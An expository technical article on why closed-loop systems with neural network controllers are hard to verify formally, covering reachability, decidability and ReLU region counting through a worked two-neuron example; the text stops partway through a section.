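# Why it is hard to formally verify control loops that contain a neural network

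## The control loop and what it means to verify it

A neural network control system is a feedback loop in which a trained neural network controls a physical system, called the plant, such as a car, an aircraft or a cart on a spring. Many times a second, the network receives the plant's state (positions, speeds, angles) and computes an input to the plant, such as an acceleration or a turn rate. Formally verifying the loop means proving mathematically that every run from every permitted starting state has a stated property, for instance that a car never gets too close to the one ahead.

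Random simulations can miss rare or unsafe behavior. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran 5,000 random simulations of a small system with four operating modes, and only 6 runs ever entered one of the modes. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no safety violation, although a more exhaustive search found one quite easily. Such sampling cannot provide a guarantee, but Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies on it because it scales to large systems.

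### The plant, the network and the control period

A differential equation describes the plant:

x' = f(x, u)

Here x is the state (in general a list of numbers), x' is its rate of change and u is the input. The network is feedforward, meaning that values pass through its layers in one direction only. Each neuron in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, list the most common ones:

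- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at zero;
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1;
- tanh(z) = (e^z - e^(-z)) / (e^z + e^(-z)), which rises smoothly from -1 to 1.

The plant's state changes continuously, but the network runs on a digital computer, which samples the state at a fixed interval (the control period), computes u once, and holds that value until the next sample. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, describes a cruise controller in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 s.

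Because the input is held constant within each period, the plant obeys an ordinary differential equation with a fixed u. If f is continuous and does not change too steeply with the state, each starting state has exactly one trajectory over that period. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* for a model that also allows for computing time, so that a command based on one sample takes effect only at the next. Simpler models, including the example that follows, treat the computation as instantaneous.

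### A loop with two neurons

The plant has two state variables, x and y:

x' = 0.5x + y

y' = -1000(y - u)

Left alone, x drifts away from zero, because the term 0.5x pushes it outward. The variable y is the output of a fast actuator, which closes most of the gap to the commanded value u within a few milliseconds. (That factor of 1000 makes the plant stiff: one of its motions dies out far faster than the motion of interest, which forces many numerical methods to take tiny steps.) The controller has one hidden layer with two ReLU neurons:

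u = ReLU(1 - x) - ReLU(-1 - x) - 1

The control period is 0.1 s. At the start, x can be anywhere in [0.5, 1.5] and y is 0. The controller must keep |x| below 2 for 2 s, which is 20 control periods.

Each neuron is either on (its argument is positive) or off, and this splits the formula for u into three linear pieces.

| Sampled x | ReLU(1 - x) | ReLU(-1 - x) | u held for the next 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
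| x ≥ 1 | off | off | -1 |
| -1 ≤ x < 1 | on | off | -x |
| x < -1 | on | on | 1 |

The network computes -x, clipped to the range from -1 to 1. At x = 2, the limit in the requirement, the outward drift 0.5x equals 1, the largest correction the network can output. Once x passes 2, no output of this controller can bring it back.

The loop is small enough to solve by hand. From x = 1.5, the network commands -1 for the first fourteen periods. The first sample below 1 comes at 1.4 s, and by 2 s x has fallen to about 0.73. From x = 0.5, x falls to about 0.17 in the same time. Runs that start between these two values stay between these two runs at every sample. The requirement therefore holds with a margin, so if a method fails to prove it, the failure is due to a limitation of the method.

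### Activation patterns and the hybrid automaton

An input's activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, define it as a vector of ones and zeros, with a one wherever a neuron's argument is positive. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU multiplies its argument by either one or zero, so the whole network is a single affine formula, a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron, because each neuron contributes one linear inequality. N neurons have 2^N combinations of on and off, but some are contradictory. In the two-neuron loop, the fourth pattern would require both x ≥ 1 and x < -1.

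A neuron is undecided if its argument can take either sign over the set of inputs being analyzed. Over the initial set [0.5, 1.5], the argument 1 - x ranges from -0.5 to 0.5, so the neuron ReLU(1 - x) is undecided. The argument -1 - x ranges from -2.5 to -1.5, so ReLU(-1 - x) is off for every input in the set.

The network and plant together can be modeled as a hybrid automaton, a model that predates neural controllers and combines continuous motion within modes with discrete switches between them. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* uses a digital controller of an analog plant as the standard case and illustrates the definition with a thermostat. Each mode has an equation, called its flow, for the temperature x, which follows x' = -0.1x while the heater is off and x' = 5 - 0.1x while it is on. The guard x < 19 means the heater can switch on once the temperature is below 19 degrees,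 and the invariant x ≥ 18 means it must switch on by the time the temperature falls to 18. In general, a switch may also reset variables to new values.

For the two-neuron loop the automaton has four variables: x, y, the held input u and a clock c. All three modes, one for each row of the table, have the same flow:

x' = 0.5x + y, y' = -1000(y - u), u' = 0, c' = 1

The invariant c ≤ 0.1 forces a switch at the end of each control period. The guards x ≥ 1, -1 ≤ x < 1 and x < -1 then determine the next mode, which may be the same as the current one. The reset sets the clock to zero and u to -1, -x or 1.

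A mode consists of an activation pattern, the region of states where that pattern holds and the smooth dynamics that apply there. In a sampled loop, the state must lie in that region only at the moment of sampling. On the run from 1.5, x drops below 1 at about 1.39 s, but u remains at -1 until the sample at 1.4 s. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) builds automata that switch differently. It replaces the equations of a nonlinear plant with a ReLU network that has a proven error bound, and this network gives the rate of change at every instant. Each mode of the resulting automaton has a polyhedron as its invariant, and the mode changes as soon as the state crosses a boundary. The paper notes that controllers, in contrast, act at discrete points in time.

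Networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons have no activation patterns, because their neurons have no on and off states. Ivanov and colleagues still turn them into hybrid automata, using the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. Each layer becomes a mode in which the neurons' values evolve continuously towards their outputs. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N continuous variables. They then compose this automaton with the plant's.

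### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Much of the work on neural network verification concerns the network in isolation, or in open loop. The task is to show that every input in a given set produces an output with some property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of classifying an image correctly under noise, and contrasts it with the closed-loop case of a car that must keep a safe distance over some time horizon. Ivanov and colleagues state the two as separate problems. The closed-loop problem is to show that a condition on the plant's initial states implies a condition on every state the plant reaches afterwards.

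In the two-neuron loop, the network's output lies in [-1, 1] for every x. This open-loop property is easy to prove, but it still holds when the plant starts at x = 2.5, from which x diverges, so proving it doesn't show that the loop behaves well. The property that matters depends on the network and the plant together. Aviation standards break a system requirement like this down into requirements on each part. Clavière and colleagues argue that deriving a requirement for a neural network alone usually fails, because the only description of what the network should do is a set of training examples, and these cover only isolated points.

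Tools built to verify networks also cannot be applied directly to the whole loop. When Ivanov and colleagues wrote, the leading tools relied on the piecewise-linear form of ReLU networks and could represent the plant only in special cases, such as linear dynamics in discrete time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) narrow this gap in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They write one time step of the loop, including the plant, as a single graph of elementary operations and bound it with the same engine that bounds networks. Chaining the steps is still difficult. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), tools that are accurate on each element in isolation give coarse results when they are concatenated around the loop, because the dependencies between inputs and outputs are lost.

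### Reachable sets, enclosures and the meaning of an answer

Most closed-loop proofs center on the reachable set, which contains all states the loop can be in at a given time or during a given interval. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, by Althoff, Frehse and Girard, defines the task as computing the states reachable from all initial states and for all admissible inputs and parameters. In the two-neuron loop, the reachable values of x at 0.1 s fill the interval from about 0.475 to 1.475. Over the whole first period they extend slightly higher, to 1.5004, because the actuator starts at zero and x climbs for a little over a millisecond before y stops the rise.

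The excess of 0.0004 is harmless here, but a check at the sampling instants alone would miss it. Clavière and colleagues similarly object that an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision avoidance system was not totally sound because it evaluated the reachable states only at discrete instants.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) points out that the exact reachable set cannot be computed for general nonlinear plants. Verifiers instead compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the exact one, usually with some excess. A flowpipe is a sequence of enclosures that together cover all trajectories of the plant over a time span. To build one, a tool first encloses every state the plant can reach during a short step, such as the first millisecond. It then moves that enclosure forward by another step, enlarges it to account for uncertainty,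 and repeats until the steps cover the whole span. If none of the enclosures touches the unsafe set, no trajectory enters that set during the span.

An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe set does not prove the loop unsafe, because the overlap may come from the excess rather than from a real trajectory. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Enclosure methods are typically sound but not complete. Abate and colleagues say this of theirs, since an unsafe run of the simplified model need not exist in the original. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe therefore returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Simulation can show that a loop is unsafe by producing a concrete failing run, but no number of good runs shows that it is safe. Even a failing run may be the result of the simulator's rounding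 and step-size errors. CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, first looks for violations by random simulation. Sasaki and colleagues report that it then confirms any violating run with set-based analysis.

### Which property to prove

"Safe" can mean several different things, which require different proofs. One is that the loop avoids a set of states, meaning that no trajectory enters the set at any time up to the horizon. In the cruise control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the lead car suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 s the distance between the cars must not fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. Staying within bounds for a finite time is the same kind of property, because the set to avoid is everything outside the bounds. Another of their benchmarks, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, requires all four state variables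 to stay between -2 and 2 for 20 s. The requirement on the two-neuron loop is also of this type.

A control loop reaches a set if every trajectory enters it in time. For the same cart, a different controller must bring the position into [-0.1, 0.2] and the velocity into [-0.9, -0.6] within 5 s. This property differs from avoidance in its logical form. Akinwande and colleagues require that for every initial state there exists a time at which the loop is in the goal set, so trajectories from different initial states may arrive at different times. A verifier often proves instead that the entire enclosure lies inside the goal at a single moment, because this stronger condition is simpler.

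Real specifications mix the two. Clavière and colleagues study ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks replace large lookup tables. An encounter begins when another aircraft comes within sensor range, which they set at 8,000 feet, and ends when it leaves that range. The other aircraft should leave within 20 s and must never come closer than 500 feet.

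All these properties cover only a finite time, so a proof for the first 2 s implies nothing about the third second. Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend finite horizons because failures often show up early if at all, and because a plant model with drifting parameters may not stay valid for long. Some applications still need safety for all time, or stability. Stability means that the state stays near a resting point and, in the stronger version that engineers usually want, also converges to it. Stepping a set forward in time does not by itself prove either property. Vincent and Schwager find that sets with guarantees for all time tend to be much harder to compute than finite-time reachable sets. The usual alternative is a certificate, a function of the state that meets local conditions which imply stability or safety for all time.

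### The order of the work

Someone who has to produce a proof, or judge one, goes through roughly these steps.

1. Choose the question. This means fixing the initial set, the property, the time span and the equations of the plant. For the two-neuron loop it also means deciding that |x| < 2 must hold at every instant and not only at the samples.

2. Bound the controller. Over the current set of states, compute a range that contains every output of the network. For x in [0.5, 1.5] the exact range of u is [-1, -0.5].

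3. Bound the plant. Hold each input in that range for one control period and build a flowpipe for the resulting motion.

4. Combine the two. The enclosure at the end of one period becomes the set of states for the next, and the loop of bounding starts again; *POLAR-Express* (2023) sets out this cycle as an algorithm. How the pieces fit together matters a great deal. If the analyst keeps the range [-1, -0.5] but forgets which u belongs to which x, the enclosure of x after one period is about [0.42, 1.53], against a true range of [0.475, 1.475]. Its upper end has risen, although every run that starts at 1.5 has come down.

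5. Refine, or change approach. If the enclosure grows until it touches the unsafe set, the analyst can split the initial set into smaller pieces, use a more precise representation of sets, retrain the network so that it is easier to bound, or give up stepping through time and look for a certificate.

6. Check the result. A "verified" answer applies to the equations, the initial set, the time span and the sampling scheme that the tool actually analysed, and each of these needs comparing with the loop that will run.

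## Which questions about the loop can be decided at all

When a verifier returns "unknown", a tighter enclosure may give an answer, or the question may belong to a class that no algorithm can answer in every case. A yes-or-no question about a class of loops is decidable if one algorithm answers it correctly for every loop in the class after finitely many steps, and undecidable otherwise.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. A question is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. A question in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Swapping yes and no turns an NP-complete question into a co-NP-complete one. For networks, "does some input violate the property?" is the NP form, with the violating input as evidence, and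 "do all inputs satisfy it?" is the co-NP form. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or co-NP-complete question, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

For a control loop, the answer depends on the activation function, the plant and the time span.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network alone violate a linear property? | decidable, NP-complete |
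| The same for a network that mixes ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation | open; NP-complete with a numerical tolerance |
| Can a ReLU controller with a linear discrete-time plant reach a bad state in a fixed number of steps? | decidable |
| The same with no limit on the number of steps | undecidable |
| Is that loop stable from every starting state? | undecidable |
| Can a loop with a nonlinear plant reach a bad state? | undecidable in general; decidable with a numerical tolerance and a time limit |

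### The network alone

Checking every activation pattern always determines whether a ReLU network satisfies a property stated as linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs. Within one pattern the network is affine, so linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern violates the property. However, a network with N neurons can have up to 2^N patterns to check.

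Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that finding a violating input is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accept the claim but find flaws in both halves of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but they did not show that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and solve one linear program. The missing bound on the digits follows from a standard fact about linear programs.

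The other half encodes 3SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, in a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, for example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes 1 - a. A clause with conditions p, q and r becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - p - q - r), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output neuron adds up the clause values, so an output of 3 means the assignment satisfies this formula.

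However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, every clause comes out as 1, even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. The construction therefore needs an extra output for each variable to expose such inputs. The one that Katz and colleagues used, which has a small tolerance ε, lets the input 2ε pass as if it were a proper truth value. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

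ReLU(1/2 - a) + ReLU(a - 1/2) - 1/2

which is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1. A fast method for deciding whether the sum can be 3 while all the extra outputs are 0 would be a fast method for 3SAT.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if the weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Capping the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem easier, because it limits the number of activation patterns, and each pattern can be checked with linear programming.

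### Few inputs and many neurons

The 3SAT construction needs a separate input for each logical variable, so the hard networks have many inputs. Controllers often have only a few, and the two-neuron loop has one. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) found that for two kinds of network, the computation needed for verification grows only polynomially with the number of neurons when everything else, including the input dimension, stays fixed.

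The first kind is a shallow network, which has a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane in the input space (a point if there is one input, a line if there are two). N hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + ... + C(N,d) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the two-neuron controller, this gives 1 + 2 = 3 regions, which are the three rows of its table. A hundred neurons with four inputs give at most about 4.1 million regions, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of on and off. The algorithm lists the regions and solves linear programs in each. Its running time grows roughly as N^(d+2) multiplied by the time needed to solve a linear program, so it grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten inputs, the same hundred neurons could have 19 trillion regions.

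The second kind is the two-level lattice network, which computes a maximum of minimums of affine functions. The two-neuron controller has this form too:

u = max(-1, min(1, -x))

Lattice networks can represent any continuous piecewise-affine function, but not always compactly. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that some deep networks have exponentially many affine pieces for their size, and a lattice version of one would have to be exponentially larger. The polynomial bound is in the size of the lattice, so converting an arbitrary deep controller may only move the computation from verification to conversion.

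*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that better algorithms are unlikely to remove the input dimension from the exponent of the running time. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, listing all regions takes time on the order of n^(hd). This is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time. Even with a single input, verification is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

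### Adding a linear plant for a fixed number of steps

The simplest plant to add is linear and moves in discrete time:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu

where x⁺ is the state at the next sample. Chaining K copies of the controller and the plant gives one larger ReLU network whose input is the initial state. Whether the loop breaks a linear bound at one of the first K samples is therefore decidable by the same search through patterns. For the two-neuron loop, 20 periods mean 40 ReLUs. (The exact map over one of its periods contains e^0.05, which is irrational, so a tool would also have to round that number and bound the error.)

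Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, extend their bounds to this loop. For a fixed state dimension, they compute the exact set of states after one step, as a union of polytopes, in time polynomial in the size of the lattice controller. The bound can still be very large, because one factor has the exponent 2^(n+1), where n is the number of state variables. For a plant with four state variables, that exponent is 32. The factor disappears if only the smallest box around the reachable set is needed. The theorems cover a single step, and an exact analysis over several steps has to repeat the computation for every polytope from the previous step.

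Their practical algorithm propagates boxes. In their experiments, it ran up to 5,000 times faster than the verification tool NNV, and its boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of the sets NNV computed.

### The loop over unlimited time

Without a limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this directly in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, using ReLU controllers and a plant that only copies its input into its state (the linear plant above with A zero and B the identity matrix).

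Their proof makes the loop run a computer program. A two-counter machine is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it (stopping at zero), or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such program whether it ever reaches its last line, STOP. Schilling and Zimmermann store the current line number p and the two counters in three state variables. They then build a network that maps each configuration of the machine to the next one. ReLUs are well suited to this. For the instruction on line L and a counter c, formulas such as these are enough:

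- Test whether the program is on line L: a = ReLU(p - L + 1) - 2 ReLU(p - L) + ReLU(p - L - 1). For whole numbers p, this is 1 if p = L and 0 otherwise.
- Add one: c becomes c + a.
- Subtract one: c becomes ReLU(c - a).
- Jump to line M if c is zero: compute z = ReLU(a - c), and let p become p + a + (M - L - 1)z.

The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the target is the set of states where p is the number of the STOP line. The loop reaches the target if and only if the program halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for all such loops would also decide halting. The network uses six hidden layers and whole-number weights. A single wide hidden layer also works, but the loop then takes seven steps for each step it took before. The loop has only one initial state, so the difficulty does not come from uncertainty about where it starts.

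The result also holds for a plant slightly more physical than one that copies its input. Suppose the plant is x' = u, with a control period of 0.1 s, and the controller outputs u = 10(N(x) - x), where N is the network just described. After one period the state is exactly N(x). Between samples, p moves linearly from one line number to another, and because STOP is the last line, p cannot pass through it on the way to another line. The sampled loop with a continuous plant therefore reaches the target if and only if the program halts.

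The argument also works for any undecidable question about iterating a continuous piecewise-affine map, because the map can be written as a ReLU network and used as the controller, with a plant that copies the network's output. Schilling and Zimmermann list several older results of this kind, including the undecidability of reachability for linear hybrid automata and a theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose activation is a ReLU cut off at 1. The objection that real plants do not have counters that grow forever does not apply to that theorem, because the neurons stay between 0 and 1 and the information is stored in ever more digits of a bounded number.

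Stability is undecidable too. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, considers global asymptotic stability, which means that every run converges to zero and that runs starting close enough to zero stay close to it. An earlier theorem had shown that no algorithm can decide this for systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat clips each entry to the range from -1 to 1. Korda observes that two ReLUs do the clipping:

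sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) - ReLU(z - 1) - 1

Setting z = -x here gives the controller of the two-neuron loop. We can turn any system of that form into a ReLU controller around a copying plant by putting a matrix in front and using one such pair of neurons for each state variable. One consequence is that there can be no formula for calculating in advance how complex a stability certificate must be.

Reachability is undecidable, but a program can still confirm that an unsafe loop is unsafe. With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, the exact set of states after each step is a finite union of polyhedra, so a program can compute these sets one step at a time and check each against the bad states. The program eventually reaches a bad state if the loop is unsafe, but runs forever if the loop is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class of plants, including linear maps with several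 modes, which can describe adaptive cruise control.

### Sigmoids, nonlinear plants and numerical tolerance

Sigmoid and tanh networks raise a different problem, because their outputs involve the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison are decidable. No one has yet determined whether they remain decidable when the exponential function is added, a question that has been open since the 1950s.

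Ivanov and colleagues give two decidability results for sigmoid networks, and both are about the network alone. They assume no plant. The first covers any number of layers with rational weights, and it holds if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This is an unproved statement in number theory which would imply that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable. (The same reasoning would cover a discrete-time plant with polynomial dynamics over a fixed number of steps, since unrolling those steps gives another statement in the same language.)

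The second result does not depend on a conjecture, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer, where each input ranges over an interval. The proof replaces each input y with e^(-y), which turns the exponentials into ordinary powers. For this to work, e^b must be rational for every constant b in the hidden layer, and the same must hold for suitably scaled interval endpoints. Ivanov and colleagues call this assumption mild because weights arbitrarily close to the original ones satisfy it. But computers store constants as rational numbers, and e raised to any nonzero rational power is irrational, so the theorem strictly applies to a close approximation of the trained network rather than the trained network itself.

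*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that the link to Tarski's question holds in both directions for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common activation ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm that could verify all such networks would settle Tarski's question, because the inverses of sigmoid and tanh combine with the fourth function to give the natural logarithm, which allows multiplication to be expressed as addition. The proof needs that fourth function, so it does not show that networks with only sigmoids and tanh are equally hard. If a tolerance of ε is acceptable, however, deciding whether the largest output is at least zero is NP-complete, which makes smooth networks roughly as hard to verify as ReLU networks.

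Tolerance matters even more when the plant is nonlinear. The exact problem is to decide, given a nonlinear differential equation, a set of initial states and an unsafe set, whether any trajectory from the initial states enters the unsafe set. Ivanov and colleagues state, citing earlier work, that this problem is undecidable except for specific subclasses of systems.

A tolerance removes one part of the difficulty, the case where the highest value a loop reaches exactly equals the limit. The two-neuron loop illustrates this, although it is linear and easy to solve. The highest value x reaches is about 1.5004. If the limit were 1.6, a moderately accurate enclosure would prove the loop safe, and if it were 1.5, an accurate simulation would show a violation. If the limit were exactly equal to the peak, a numerical method could compute digit after digit without ever determining whether the two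 numbers differ.

Delta-decidability avoids such ties by letting the user pick a small number δ. The algorithm must then answer either that the loop is safe or that it becomes unsafe when all constraints are relaxed by δ. With a limit of 1.501 and δ = 0.001, both answers are true, and the algorithm may return either. A "safe" answer is a proof, but the other answer is weaker than a counterexample, since it may mean only that the loop comes within δ of the unsafe set. Ivanov and colleagues note that reachability is decidable in this sense for hybrid systems whose dynamics a computer can evaluate to any desired precision, and that sigmoid networks meet this condition.

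Even the relaxed question is decidable only with a bound on time. In the counter-machine loop, p is always a whole number at the samples, so enlarging the target by 0.1 in every direction changes nothing there, and halting remains undecidable. Decidability also does not make a tool fast. Ivanov and colleagues tried dReach, which has a delta-decidability guarantee, and report that it did not scale past a few dozen variables in their examples. For their case studies they used Flow*, a flowpipe tool that has no such guarantee but handled a few hundred variables.

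### What the theorems imply for one controller

An undecidability theorem applies to a whole class of loops and does not make any particular loop unprovable. It does imply that every sound verifier will fail to prove some safe loops in Schilling and Zimmermann's class, however long it runs. If a sound verifier could eventually prove every safe loop in the class, running it alongside the step-by-step search for violations would decide every case, which the theorem rules out.

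Although the general question is undecidable, a few lines of algebra settle it for the two-neuron loop if the actuator responds instantly. A sample x between 1 and 2 is followed by x - 0.0513(2 - x), which is smaller. Samples between -2 and -1 behave symmetrically, and a sample between -1 and 1 is multiplied by about 0.95. Between samples, x moves steadily from one value to the next. Every run that starts with |x| below 2 therefore stays in that range and converges to zero.

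NP-completeness also describes the worst case as problems grow, so it is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze a fixed network with a few hundred neurons. In practice, the difficulty depends more on how many neurons are undecided over the set under analysis, because only those add patterns to check. For x in [0.5, 1.5], the two-neuron controller has one undecided neuron, so two linear programs can answer any linear question about its output. With 50 undecided neurons, the same approach could need up to 2^50 (about 10^15) linear programs, unless most of the patterns turn out to be contradictory.

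## Counting the modes of a ReLU controller and tracking them exactly

There are three ways to count the linear pieces of a ReLU controller with N neurons: all 2^N conceivable activation patterns, the regions that actually exist, or only the regions that contain states under analysis. For the two-neuron controller and the initial set [0.5, 1.5], these counts are 4, 3 and 2. An exact method has to analyze only the regions that contain those states, but it must do so at every control period, and the number of cases can multiply from one period to the next.

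### One hidden layer

The earlier bound on the regions of a single hidden layer follows from adding the neurons' hyperplanes one at a time. Let r(N, n) be the largest number of regions that N hyperplanes can cut out of an n-dimensional space. Suppose N - 1 hyperplanes are already in place, and add one more. The old hyperplanes cross the new one and divide it into at most r(N - 1, n - 1) pieces, because within the new hyperplane there is one dimension fewer. Each of these pieces cuts one existing region in two, so

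r(N, n) = r(N - 1, n) + r(N - 1, n - 1)

Binomial coefficients obey the same rule. Starting from a single region when there are no hyperplanes, the rule gives

r(N, n) = C(N,0) + C(N,1) + ... + C(N,n)

The unicycle benchmark in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report gives an idea of the scale. The plant is a simple car model with four state variables (two coordinates, an angle and a speed), and the controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The documentation of JuliaReach, one of the competing tools, confirms that every layer uses ReLU, including the output layer. For 500 neurons and four inputs, the bound is

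1 + 500 + 124,750 + 20,708,500 + 2,573,031,125 = 2,593,864,876

That is about 2.59 billion regions, compared with 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) conceivable patterns. Each of the two output neurons can split each region in two, which raises the limit to about 10.4 billion.

The benchmark's initial set is tiny by comparison, a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in angle and speed. Only neurons that are undecided over the box can divide it, so the same formula applies with N replaced by the number of undecided neurons. If 20 neurons were undecided, the box would intersect at most 6,196 regions, compared with 2^20 (about a million) combinations of on and off. CORA proves the benchmark's property in 8.0 s using set enclosures, without listing any regions.

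### Deeper networks

A neuron in the second hidden layer no longer switches across a single flat hyperplane. Its argument is affine within each region of the first layer, but the formula changes from region to region, so the switching surface bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. Within one first-layer region, however, the second layer's n₂ neurons are again just n₂ hyperplanes, and they cut that region into at most r(n₂, n) pieces. The same holds for every later layer, so the bounds multiply:

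r(n₁, n) × r(n₂, n) × ... × r(n_L, n)

VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark from the same competition, uses nine ReLU networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Since r(20, 3) is 1,351, the product over the five layers is 1,351^5, or about 4.5 × 10^15. A single layer of 100 neurons could have at most 166,751 regions.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, trace the first bounds on the number of linear regions in terms of width and depth to work by Pascanu and colleagues and by Montúfar and colleagues, both from 2014. Montúfar and colleagues obtained a lower bound by folding the input space. Six ReLUs can compute a zigzag that crosses the interval [0, 1] six times. A layer that assigns six neurons to each of three inputs can therefore lay 6^3 = 216 copies of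 the input cube on top of one another, and any boundary drawn by a later layer appears in all 216 copies. Four such layers followed by an ordinary layer of 20 neurons give 216^4 × 1,351 regions, or about 2.9 × 10^12. A network the size of VerticalCAS could have trillions of regions if someone chose its weights for that purpose.

Serra and colleagues lowered the upper bound in 2018 by accounting for how many neurons in each layer are on. If only j neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most j dimensions, so the next layer can divide it in at most j dimensions. This change matters most for networks with a narrow layer.

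Folding needs carefully matched weights, which random networks lack. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average number of regions over random weights grows no faster than roughly N^n/n!, whatever the depth, where N is the total number of neurons and n is the number of inputs. For 100 neurons and three inputs, this is about 167,000, nearly the same as for a single layer of 100 neurons. The estimate leaves out a factor that depends on how the weights are drawn, and a trained controller need not behave like a random one.

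The number also falls when some inputs are known exactly. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the time input starts at 25 and the climb rate starts at one of four exact values, so only the relative altitude varies at the first sample, over an interval 4 feet wide. With one free input, r(20, 1) is 21 and the product drops to 21^5, or about 4.1 million, before accounting for how short the interval is.

### What counts as a region, and how hard it is to count them

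Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some count activation patterns, while others count pieces of the function the network computes. One of their example networks has two inputs, x and y, and six neurons, and it computes max(-y, min(0, -x)). Of the 64 conceivable activation patterns, seven occur. Two of the seven hold only along a ray, which leaves five regions with any area. The function uses only three formulas: 0, -x and -y.

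A verifier that separates modes by activation pattern may waste work by tracking several modes where one would be enough. For example, the network ReLU(-x) - ReLU(x) has two regions by activation pattern but computes -x everywhere.

Stargalla and colleagues detect such cancellations in polynomial time when the network has one hidden layer. They group the neurons that switch on the same hyperplane and check whether the kinks in each group cancel. If they cancel in every group, the function is affine.

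Finding the exact number of regions is much harder. Even with one hidden layer, it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The proof starts from a set of hyperplanes through the origin and picks a point that lies on none of them. Each hyperplane becomes a neuron that is on at that point, and the network adds up the neurons' outputs. The network's regions are the cells between the hyperplanes, and counting such cells is #P-complete. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region. Under common complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number within an exponential factor.

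These results concern networks whose number of inputs can grow. For a network with four inputs and one hidden layer, Ferlez and Shoukry's algorithm lists all regions in polynomial time. But there is no general shortcut for counting the regions before listing them. In practice, analysts can use the upper bounds and the number of undecided neurons as guides to the count.

### How modes multiply over time

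The regions of the controller are only the start, because the loop runs the controller again at every sample. In the two-neuron loop, suppose that the actuator responds instantly. (Its real lag shifts x by only about 0.001.) Holding u for one control period then gives

x⁺ = 1.0513x + 0.1025u

With the controller's three formulas for u inserted, this is the sampled map that already showed that x converges to zero.

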